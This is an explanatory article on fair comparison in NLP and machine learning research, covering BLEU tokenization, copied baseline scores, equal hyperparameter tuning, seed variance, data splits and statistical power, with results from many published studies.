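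A translation's score depends on what the scoring program counts as a word. Suppose the reference is "a low-cost plan" and the system writes "a low-price plan". If the program treats a hyphenated word as one unit, two of the three units match and neither of the two-unit sequences does. If it splits at hyphens and counts the hyphen as a unit, four of the five units match, as do two of the four two-unit sequences. The same translation therefore scores much higher under the second method.

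Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations in 12 language directions after processing the output and references in several common ways. The scores differed by about 1.0 point on average and by up to 1.8. For German to English, a widely used tokenizer gave 31.2 and the official tokenizer of WMT, the main annual translation competition, gave 33.0. Ignoring capitalization as well raised the score to 34.2, so two papers could report scores 3 points apart for identical translations. Readers can't apply a fixed correction, because the official tokenizer lowered the English-to-Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0.

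Post then tried to identify the settings used in seven influential papers and could not do so for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. An early version of Post's own pipeline had altered the reference by mistake, which moved scores by half a point. To fix this, Post wrote SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference itself, takes the system's output as ordinary text and applies its own tokenization. It also prints a short code that records every setting, so scores with the same code are comparable.

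Perplexity has a similar problem, because it averages a model's prediction error over tokens. If two models give a text the same total log-probability of −60, the one that splits it into 20 tokens has a perplexity of e^(60/20), or 20.1, and the one that splits it into 25 has a perplexity of 11.0. *GlotEval* (2025) therefore ranks language models by their total log-probability.

### What copied scores hide

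Marie and colleagues surveyed 769 translation papers, recording each paper's metrics, any human evaluation, any significance test, any copied scores, the use of SacreBLEU, and whether systems with copied scores had used identical data. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% relied on it alone. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) relied only on BLEU, copied scores without SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data. Copying also tends to rule out a significance test, because authors who copy a score do not have the translations behind it.

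Marie and colleagues then rescored submissions to the 2020 WMT competition. Splitting the text more aggressively and standardizing its punctuation raised the BLEU score of one Japanese-to-English system from 25.5 to 27.8 and that of one Chinese-to-English system from 36.6 to 39.5. Under the original scoring, the Japanese-to-English system ranked second, behind a rival with 26.6. A paper that copied the rival's 26.6 but scored this system on the processed text would therefore have reported a 1.2-point lead, although the system was 1.1 points behind when both were scored the same way. The same processing raised the system's score on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters, only from 0.536 to 0.541. Both chrF and the human judges ranked the system first.

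Data preparation mattered as much. Developers often drop long sentence pairs from the training data and seldom mention it. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum sentence length from 120 tokens to 60, an English-to-German system's score fell from 30.9 to 26.6. They did not rerun the systems in the surveyed papers, so some conclusions that the survey counts as unsupported may still be right.

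### Test questions that favor one system

Two systems can answer the same questions under the same scoring and still not be on equal terms. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained existing language models further so that they would reason in Greek. For a mathematics test they had 250 school-level word problems that people had translated into Greek, and they added 1,095 that a commercial language model had translated. With the machine-translated problems included, the fine-tuned model appeared to beat its base by 0.6 points. On the human-translated problems alone, the base led by 1.1. Their breakdown of the mathematics scores has a wider swing:

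| Model | Human-translated | Machine-translated |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Fine-tuned on selected reasoning examples | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all reasoning examples | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning, then on ordinary conversation too | 87.6 | 90.4 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace the swing to the commercial model that translated the test problems, which had also written the Greek mathematical reasoning in the training data. The fine-tuned models, unlike the base model, had therefore been trained on its style of Greek. The usual check for leaked test questions, a search for long runs of identical words in the training and test data, had worked on their logic test, where 175 of 450 questions overlapped with the training pool. It found nothing in mathematics because the problems were new and only the style was familiar.

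The explanation is plausible but not proven. The two sets contain different problems, so the machine-translated ones may be harder, although that would not explain why all three fine-tuned versions did better on them. Translating the same 250 problems both ways would settle the question. The base model's lead on the human-translated problems is also small, since 1.1 points is about three problems out of 250. Its 4.9-point drop on the machine-translated set is stronger evidence, at about three standard errors.

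### A checklist

- Compare the number of training sequences as well as the amount of text. RoBERTa's run on BERT's own text processed three times as many.
- Give the older model every improvement it can use before measuring the gap, as Nityasya and colleagues did for ELMo.
- Compare at more than one training length, because left-to-right models can lead early and lose later.
- Rebuild the older system first. If the published score does not come back, look for an unreported step, such as the cleaning of the taggers' dictionary.
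- Score the plain-text output of every system with one program and publish its settings. Tokenization alone moved Post's scores by up to 1.8 points.
- Rerun older translation systems instead of copying their scores, and give them the same filtered data. A sentence-length limit cost one system 4.3 points.
- Find out who or what wrote the test questions, and keep a human-made subset like the 250 Greek problems.

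## Giving every method the same tuning

Two systems can share a pretrained model, training text and scoring program and still differ in how long their developers searched for good hyperparameters. A method that does well at one learning rate may do badly at another, so a new method can beat an old one simply because its developers tried more settings.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, describe unequal tuning of new methods and baselines as nearly unavoidable. Developers run a new method many times and adjust its settings along the way. The baseline often keeps settings that someone else chose for other data or a smaller model, and the developers gain nothing from making it stronger. Some tuned choices are also hard to recognize as settings because they are built into the released code.

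Readers usually cannot tell how unequal the tuning effort was. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a major 2018 NLP conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

Researchers list every adjustable choice in either method and make it available in both wherever it makes sense. They then run the same search procedure for each method with the same tuning budget, pick the best settings on validation data, and use the test set once. Two re-evaluations from the 2010s followed most of these steps, and in both, the older methods matched or outperformed newer ones.

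### Word vectors

A word vector represents a single word, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Older methods build these vectors by counting how often each word occurs near each other word, its context. They then compute the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when a word w and a context c occur together more often than chance would predict. The PPMI method sets negative values to zero and uses the resulting table directly. The SVD method compresses the table into a few hundred numbers per word.

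The program word2vec, released in 2013, trains vectors to distinguish real word-context pairs from random ones. GloVe, released in 2014, fits vectors to the logarithms of the pair counts. In a systematic comparison in 2014, Baroni and colleagues found that word2vec beat count-based methods by a clear margin on many tests.

Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, had reason to doubt that the algorithm explained word2vec's advantage. Two of them had already shown that word2vec's training pushes the product of a word vector and a context vector toward PMI(w, c) − log k, where k is the number of random pairs per real pair. Word2vec and the older count-based methods therefore use nearly the same information. Levy and colleagues looked for the source of the advantage in smaller design choices, some of which the word2vec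 papers mention only in passing or not at all, and applied these choices to the count-based methods.

| Design choice | In word2vec or GloVe | For count-based vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Distance weighting | Nearby context words count for more | Weight the pairs in the same way before counting |
| Subsampling | word2vec randomly deletes very frequent words | Delete them from the text before counting |
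| Random pairs | word2vec trains on k random pairs per real pair | Subtract log k from PMI before setting negative values to zero |
| Context smoothing | word2vec draws random contexts in proportion to count^0.75 | Use count^0.75 instead of the count when computing P(c) |
| Added context vectors | GloVe adds a word's vector as a context to its vector as a word | Do the same for SVD (PPMI's table is unsuitable) |
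| Symmetry | word2vec treats word and context vectors alike | Reduce or drop the weights that SVD normally puts on the word side |

Subsampling deletes each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is 0.00001. A word that makes up a thousandth of the text therefore loses about 90% of its occurrences.

Context smoothing reduces PMI's known bias toward rare contexts. Because P(c) is in the denominator, a rare context gets a high value after appearing with a word just once by chance. Suppose one context occurs 16 times and another 10,000 times, a ratio of 1 to 625. Raising both counts to the power 0.75 gives 8 and 1,000, a ratio of 1 to 125, which lowers the rare context's PMI. Smoothing raised PPMI's scores by about 3 points per test on average.

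Levy and colleagues built 672 sets of vectors from the same copy of English Wikipedia. Six tests compared the vectors' similarities with human ratings, and two used analogy questions, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?". The researchers chose settings on half of each test set and scored them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table gives results for a context window of two words on each side, with the similarity tests averaged and every score multiplied by 100.

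| Method | Similarity, extras off | Similarity, tuned | Google analogies, extras off | Google analogies, tuned | MSR analogies, extras off | MSR analogies, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 55.3 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 43.9 | 53.5 |
| SVD | 61.2 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 59.1 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| word2vec | 58.5 | 63.0 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 59.2 | 64.4 |
| GloVe | 53.2 | 57.3 | 46.5 | 66.6 | 57.6 | 59.1 |

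These data also show how the 2014 result could arise. With its recommended settings, word2vec averages 60.8 on the similarity tests, 5.7 points more than the 55.1 for textbook SVD with the usual weights and no extras. After tuning, SVD is 0.3 points ahead. Levy and colleagues attribute the contradiction with Baroni's team to this mismatch, because that team had used smoothing and random pairs for word2vec but not for the other methods.

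Some of word2vec's advantage survived. It still led PPMI by 11 points on the MSR analogies, which test grammatical forms, and its best Google result across all window sizes beat PPMI's best by 3.7 points. It also trained fastest and used the least memory. The count-based methods needed too much memory to run on a larger collection of 10.5 billion words.

The tuning was still not quite equal, because the methods have different numbers of settings. SVD had 432 variants, word2vec 144, PPMI 72 and GloVe only 24. Scoring on held-out halves keeps a setting that did well by chance from inflating the result, but a larger search is still more likely to include a good setting. SVD's tie with word2vec may therefore overstate SVD's quality slightly, and GloVe's poor results on similarity may partly reflect its small search.

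### Recurrent networks

Before Transformers became standard, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM (1997) uses gates to control what the memory keeps. Recurrent highway networks (2016) apply several processing steps to each token, and an automated search through thousands of designs produced the NAS cell (2016). Both newer designs had much lower reported perplexity than the LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection.

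Melis and colleagues gave every network the same parameter budget, either 10 or 24 million, and used an automatic tuner, Google Vizier, to divide it between word vectors and the recurrent part. Vizier fits a statistical model to the results so far and proposes the settings with the largest expected improvement. It also set the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three or four kinds of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing the text.

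The tuner needed about 1,500 trials to find its best four-layer LSTM. A plain grid with five values for each of six settings would take 5⁶, or 15,625, trials to get near the same result. (Melis and colleagues print 6⁵, nearly 8,000, which swaps the two numbers.)

| Network | Published perplexity, 24–25M parameters | Retuned, 10M | Retuned, 24M |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
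| NAS cell | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

Retuning at 24 million parameters improved the LSTM by 20.1 points, the highway network by 3.2 and the NAS cell by 4.3. The highway network's published results had put it 13.0 points ahead of the LSTM, but after retuning it was 3.9 behind. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its developers had already tuned it well, but they could not rule out that their own setup favored LSTMs.

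Some of the 20 points came from two 2016 techniques that the highway network used and the published LSTM, from 2014, lacked, rather than from better values for existing settings. The first shares one table of word vectors between the network's input and output. The second, variational dropout, switches off the same units at every step of a sequence. Removing either technique from the retuned LSTM raised its perplexity to 63.2 or 64.5. Another team had already combined both in an LSTM with 28 million parameters and reached 69.0, so the highway network's lead over the best comparable published LSTM was 3.6 points rather than 13.

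The LSTM's win over the NAS cell is less secure. The gap is 1.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, but they tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers and the NAS cell with only one. The one-layer networks were effectively tied at 59.5 and 59.7. The highway network they tested also had only five processing steps per token, half as many as the published one.

Settings that work well on one dataset may also work badly on another. Earlier papers had reported results on Wikitext-2, a collection about twice the size of the Penn Treebank, with settings tuned on the Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues did this with a one-layer LSTM of 24 million parameters, its perplexity on Wikitext-2 was 76.3. Tuning the same network on Wikitext-2 lowered its perplexity to 65.9. The highway network and the NAS cell, also tuned on Wikitext-2, reached 75.6 and 69.8. The LSTM was therefore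 the best of the three, but it would have ranked last if it alone had used the Penn Treebank settings.

### Expected best validation score

Few researchers can run 1,500 trials per method, and the method that does best after 1,500 may not do best after ten. *Show Your Work* therefore estimates how good the best result would be, on average, after any given number of trials.

Suppose a researcher picks settings at random, so that each trial produces an independent validation score V. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v:

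P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

The probability that the best score is exactly v is this quantity minus the probability that all n scores are below v. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best. Nobody knows the true distribution of V, but a researcher who has run B trials can use the observed scores instead. Sorted from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_B, they give

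expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ ]

The expected best score from n tuning trials is the average highest score in n random draws, with replacement, from the observed scores. Calculating it needs no extra training runs.

In an invented example, three trials per method give scores of 38, 39 and 40 for the baseline and 30, 36 and 42 for the new method. For one draw, each score has a weight of 1/3, so the averages are 39.0 and 36.0. For two draws, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the baseline's expected best score is (38 + 3 × 39 + 5 × 40)/9 = 39.4 and the new method's is (30 + 3 × 36 + 5 × 42)/9 = 38.7. For three draws, the weights are 1/27, 7/27 and 19/27, which give 39.7 and 40.0. The baseline is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and the new method is slightly better at three. A paper that reported only the best scores would show a gain of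 2 points but not that the gain depends on the number of trials.

*Show Your Work* found the same pattern in real comparisons. On a sentiment test with five categories, logistic regression, a simple classifier, had a higher expected score than a convolutional neural network for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network was better after that. In another sentiment test, with the budget measured in time, the best word representation was GloVe for budgets under two hours, ELMo with its weights frozen between about six hours and a day, and ELMo with its weights trained further at ten days.

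The curves can also reveal unreported tuning. One well-known question-answering system needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, before its expected best score reached the published one, though its developers had reported no hyperparameter search.

Equal numbers of trials do not make a comparison entirely fair, as *Show Your Work* concedes, partly because researchers know from experience where to search for a popular method's best settings. The way they search also matters. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) analyzes how the choice of hyperparameters can lead even careful researchers to inconsistent conclusions about which algorithm is better. It offers a defense that rules out such contradictions within a fixed time budget but cannot guarantee that the conclusion is true.

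When tuning budgets are unequal, a win by the method with fewer trials can still support a claim that it is better, because tuning it further would not reverse the result. If the method with more trials wins, the cause may be the method or the extra tuning.

### The criticism of the estimator

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula's estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial. Drawing with replacement can pick the same score twice, and a repeated score cannot raise the maximum. Their unbiased alternative averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials.

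With the invented scores, which method wins depends on the estimator. The baseline's three possible pairs have best scores of 39, 40 and 40, and the new method's have 36, 42 and 42.

| Trials | Baseline, with replacement | New method, with replacement | Baseline, without | New method, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |

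At two trials, the original formula ranks the baseline higher and the unbiased one ranks the new method higher. The new method's scores are further apart, so repeated draws lower its estimate more under the original formula. Tang and colleagues found a realistic case of this in a simulation based on document-classification results. With 25 observed trials, the original formula on average ranked a simple feed-forward network above an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was truly better.

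They also criticized the common practice of putting confidence intervals around the expected best score by resampling the observed trials, because resampling can never produce a score higher than the best one seen. Once the budget reached 20 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They accepted that their formula is biased but showed that the unbiased one varies more between sets of trials, and that in their simulation the original was closer to the truth on average. They then ran 100 real trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler classifier, and repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. The unbiased formula picked the worse model more often. When n equals the number of trials run, that formula returns the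 highest observed score, so one lucky run can decide the comparison.

Both sides are right about their own cases. With 100 trials, Dodge and colleagues found little difference between the estimators, so it is safest to run many more trials than the largest budget on the curve. With three trials per method, as in the invented example, neither formula can show which method is better.

### One shared recipe or separate tuning

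Equal tuning is much harder with large language models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimates that training one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. Researchers who cannot afford hundreds of such runs must either train every method with one shared recipe or tune each method a little.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) argue for using one training recipe throughout in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, which compares nine collections of pretraining text. They chose the recipe using models with 1.3 billion parameters and two collections, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and applied it to the others without retuning. They say that tuning for each collection would confound the quality of the text with the amount of tuning, and would make the models less useful as common reference points. They acknowledge that their scores do not show the best each collection can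 do, and that the recipe may suit C4 and FineWeb-Edu better than the rest.

That possible bias strengthens one of their findings. Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM generally beat FineWeb-Edu, even though FineWeb-Edu helped to shape the recipe and the other two collections played no part in tuning. Retuning for those two could only have widened their lead. A win for FineWeb-Edu would have been much harder to interpret.

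Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also used a shared recipe to compare architecture changes. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, compromised by tuning the learning rate separately for each type of optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) but not for each architecture.

Advocates of separate tuning object that any shared recipe was developed for some method and favors that method. Levy and colleagues' results contain an extreme example. Training on more than one random pair per real pair improved word2vec on every test, but the equivalent change made SVD worse on every test, lowering its scores by about 14 points on both analogy tests. Using the value that worked best for word2vec for both methods would have put SVD at an unfair disadvantage, even though the settings matched.

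In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier finding that language models do better if they first train on synthetic data, such as grids of symbols that change according to a fixed rule. They reproduced the gain, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. When they drew the starting values of the token vectors from a much narrower range, both methods improved, but the baseline improved more, and the gap closed. The original comparison had used the same starting values for both methods, and those values put the baseline at a disadvantage. When each method had its best starting values and synthetic training got extra computation, synthetic training still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but not with a billion.

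Allen-Zhu chose the two or three best learning rates for every model, including the baseline, from a wider search. Tuned this way, an ordinary Transformer with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points above Nvidia's published baseline for the same data and training budget. A paper that copied Nvidia's score could have credited those 2.5 points to almost any new method. The Canon layers that Allen-Zhu proposed, which mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it, added 0.8 points at that size on a similar set of benchmarks.

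Allen-Zhu's summary tables give each task's best score across the learning rates, which amounts to choosing the learning rate by test score. The same paper also includes a stricter comparison that avoids this problem. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the average of 13 benchmarks.

### How much a borrowed recipe costs

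In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse architectures perform when they are not tuned separately. They tuned five architectures separately, changing one setting at a time over two rounds, then trained each again with the standard Transformer's recipe. The table shows the prediction error (loss) after a billion training tokens, where lower is better. The boundary operator rescales the network's internal state between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier block's output.

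| Architecture | Standard Transformer's recipe | Its own recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 3.3275 | 3.3279 |
| Standard with boundary operator | 3.3135 | 3.3057 |
| Deeper standard Transformer | 3.2869 | 3.2772 |
| Looped, same weights on each pass | 3.2777 | 3.2704 |
| Looped, separate weights on each pass | 3.2697 | 3.2563 |

The other four architectures did worse by 0.007 to 0.013 with the borrowed recipe than with their own. Their order did not change, but the gains were distorted. The boundary operator, which adds almost no parameters or computation, improved the standard Transformer by 0.014 with the borrowed recipe and by 0.022 with its own, so sharing the recipe understated the benefit by about a third. Sharing the recipe also overstated the lead of the looped model, which reuses its weights, over the deeper Transformer, which does the same amount of computation. That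 lead was 0.009 with the borrowed recipe and 0.007 with separate ones, because the deeper Transformer benefited more from tuning.

These figures are a rough guide for other small models that share a recipe. Sengupta reports that mixture-of-experts layers lowered the loss by 0.098 on average, which a mismatched recipe is unlikely to explain. Adding a gate to the attention output, at a matched parameter budget, changed the loss by only 0.002, and a learning rate chosen for the gate could plausibly turn that into a small gain.

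Recipes may not transfer to longer training either. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the learning rate selected for a long run of a billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 design was about 3.6 times the value predicted from shorter runs. The researchers then reused the recipe for a second design, OLMo3, without tuning it. If OLMo3 had trailed Qwen3.5, that would have been weak evidence of a worse design, because the recipe had been tuned only for Qwen3.5.

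Many researchers now work between the two positions. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned each optimizer on small models first, then kept most settings and retuned only the learning rate when the schedule changed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned each optimizer separately in three phases. The table shows which conclusions the main designs can support.

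| Design and result | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Recipe tuned for the baseline, and the new method wins | The new method is better, and its own tuning would probably widen the gain |
| Recipe tuned for the new method, and the new method wins | The new method is better for people who use that recipe |
| Recipe tuned for neither | Swapping the methods changes the result by this much under this recipe |
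| Each method tuned with the same budget | One method is better after that much searching |
| New method tuned with a larger budget, and it wins | Little, since the extra searching may explain the gain |

The right design also depends on who will use the result. A team with a fixed training pipeline and no money for new searches should care about performance under its own recipe. Someone who wants to know whether an idea is good needs separate tuning with equal budgets. When neither design is practical at full size, researchers can run Chen and colleagues' test on a small model, since it needs only one extra run per method after the separate tuning. If the methods rank the same with the borrowed recipe as with their own, the choice of design matters less for the ranking, but it may still change the size of the gain.

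## Telling a gain from random variation

Even against a matched baseline, a new method may score half a point higher by chance, because each run's score depends on its random seed. Researchers call the spread among repeated runs of the same system the noise floor, and they cannot tell a smaller gain from chance.

### Where chance enters a score

| Source of chance | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
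| Initial weights | Retrain with new starting values and the same data order |
| Order of the training data | Retrain with a new order and the same starting values |
| Hardware arithmetic | Retrain with every seed fixed |
| The moment training stops | Score the last several saved copies of one model |
| Random choices while answering | Score one trained model several times |
| The questions in the test set | Calculate the error from the number of questions, or resample them |
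| The division into training and test data | Divide the data again and retrain |

Hardware can make training results vary because processors that share a calculation may add numbers in a different order each time. The order affects rounding in the last digits, and these small differences can grow during training. *The FID Lottery* (2026) isolated this effect by training an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed. It attributes the variation between ordinary runs to the random draws rather than to the arithmetic.

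Changing both the initial weights and the data order produced only slightly more variation than changing either alone. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models with new initial weights, a new data order or both, five times each. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 with new weights, 0.0072 with a new order and 0.0082 with both. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the image generators behaved the same way. A small change anywhere seems to alter the whole run, so fixing one seed removes little of the noise.

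The limited size of the test set also adds random error. A model that answers a share p of n questions correctly has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.3 points for a model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. Published error bars often include only this error. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their Greek reasoning models with new seeds, the variation was roughly twice the ±3.4 points they expected from the size of the test set.

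Scores also vary when a language model chooses its words partly at random. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) scored the same trained models with three sampling seeds, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 competition problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30.

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can use copies saved during training to estimate how noisy its benchmark scores are. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a billion-parameter model's accuracy on one science test varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 copies. They also trained 20 such models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last copies of one run also tended to vary more between the separately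 trained models (R² of 0.82 for weights and 0.86 for order). Researchers can therefore use one run to identify noisy benchmarks, but not to measure exactly how noisy they are.

A benchmark with little noise can still be of little use if the models all score about the same on it. Heineman and colleagues therefore divided the largest gap between models' scores by the noise. This ratio predicted fairly well (R² of 0.63) how often a ranking of training texts made with small models held for the billion-parameter model, but neither the gap nor the noise did so on its own.

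### Repeated runs of two taggers

Named-entity recognition labels the names of people, places and organizations in a text. In 2016 Ma and Hovy reported an F1 score of 91.21 for a recurrent network and claimed a significant improvement over a similar system by Lample and colleagues, which had scored 90.94. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) ran both systems many times, changing only the random seed.

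| System | Published | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

Ma and Hovy reported a gain of 0.27 points, but their system's median score was 0.17 points below the other system's. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two runs of Ma and Hovy's own system would differ by about 0.27 points on average, as much as the reported gain. None of the 86 runs reached the published 91.21, so the original setup may have differed in some other way too. The two designs differed mainly in how they represented the letters of a word, and with all other settings equal, this made no significant difference on this task.

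Reimers and Gurevych then trained 1,830 network configurations twice each, with different seeds, on five tagging tasks. The median difference between the two runs was 0.17 to 0.72 points, depending on the task. In the most extreme case, one seed gave 82.5 and the other 74.3.

Picking the best seed on validation data did not solve the problem. For Lample and colleagues' system, validation and test scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23. The run with the best validation score got 90.31 on the test set, and the run with the second-best validation score got 91.00. Reimers and Gurevych recommend comparing whole distributions of scores.

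### Repeated runs of BERT

Pretraining does not remove the variation. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large BERT model 2,100 times on four tasks from the GLUE collection, changing only two random seeds. One seed set the starting values of the final layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, and the other set the order of the training examples. They paired every seed of one kind with every seed of the other, using 25 of each on the three small tasks and 15 of each on SST, a larger sentiment test.

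| Task | Earlier published BERT scores | Best of all runs | Standard deviation | Same, with initial weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 88.0, 90.7 | 91.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| RTE (logical consequence) | 70.0, 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 60.6, 62.1 | 67.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| SST (sentiment) | 92.5, 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Scores on the small tasks vary so much partly because some runs failed to learn and did no better than always giving the most common answer. Initial weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation.

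On MRPC, the best of 625 BERT runs beat the published scores of RoBERTa and ALBERT, both 90.9, although those models are newer and generally better. The comparison favors BERT, since the newer models would presumably also improve with as many attempts. The researchers also picked the best run by its score on the same 409 validation examples used for the comparison, so part of its lead over earlier BERT scores is luck.

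### New divisions of the same data

Researchers working on the same task usually share one standard division of the data. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, asked whether rankings on the standard division would hold on other divisions. They chose nine English part-of-speech taggers published from 2000 to 2018 with claims of record accuracy. Three would not compile or run. The other six came close to their published scores on the standard division of the Penn Treebank, with accuracies from 96.46% for the oldest to 97.74% for the newest. Every difference between them was statistically significant.

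McNemar's significance test uses only the words that exactly one of two taggers gets right. If the taggers are equally good, each should be right on about half of these words. The 2011 Stanford tagger scored 0.13 percentage points higher than LAPOS, another 2011 tagger, a difference of about 170 words out of 129,654.

Gorman and Bedrick then made 20 random divisions of the data, retrained the taggers on each and counted how often the newer one was significantly better. They did the same with OntoNotes, which includes much of the same newspaper text, relabeled by one experienced annotator.

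| Comparison | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the ranking therefore stayed the same. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that a system can fit the standard division without being a real improvement. That conclusion is more convincing for OntoNotes, where the Stanford tagger scored below LAPOS in 14 of 20 divisions. On the Penn Treebank, the Stanford tagger scored below LAPOS in only two, so it may well be slightly better there, but by too little to pass a strict test.

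Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random divisions also overstate performance. Researchers can instead make the division deliberately hard, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Gorman and Bedrick's own scores were slightly higher on the random divisions, which they attribute to shuffling single sentences. In the standard division, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in one training document and once in the test set. Shuffling spreads such words more evenly, which makes the test easier than a test on new articles would be.

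### Statistical power

The opposite mistake is to miss a real gain. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Suppose 65% of all people prefer system B to system A. A test with 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 people will find one only about 30% of the time. The smaller test reaches significance only if at least 18 people, or 72%, choose B, so every significant result it produces exaggerates the true 65%.

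*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined the statistical power of model comparisons on GLUE. Card and colleagues recorded 119 accuracy comparisons and 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers. Few of the papers reported significance tests, so the researchers used the other comparisons to predict how large each gain should be and how often the two models would agree. They estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been statistically significant.

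| Task | Test items | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | Average gain claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was at most about half of what the test could reliably detect. Gains in later papers were likely to be even harder to detect, because some of the claimed gains were over weaker models than the 2020 leaders, and improvements tend to shrink as scores approach 100%. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. For translation, they estimate that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about a 75% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 BLEU point. All of these figures account only for random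 variation in the choice of test items, and differences between random seeds add more.

### How many runs a gain needs

To compare two systems over several seeds, researchers can estimate the number of runs per system from the variance between runs, which is the square of the standard deviation:

n ≈ 15.7 × variance / gain²

The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from a 5% significance threshold, 0.84 comes from 80% power, and the 2 is there because both systems' averages vary.

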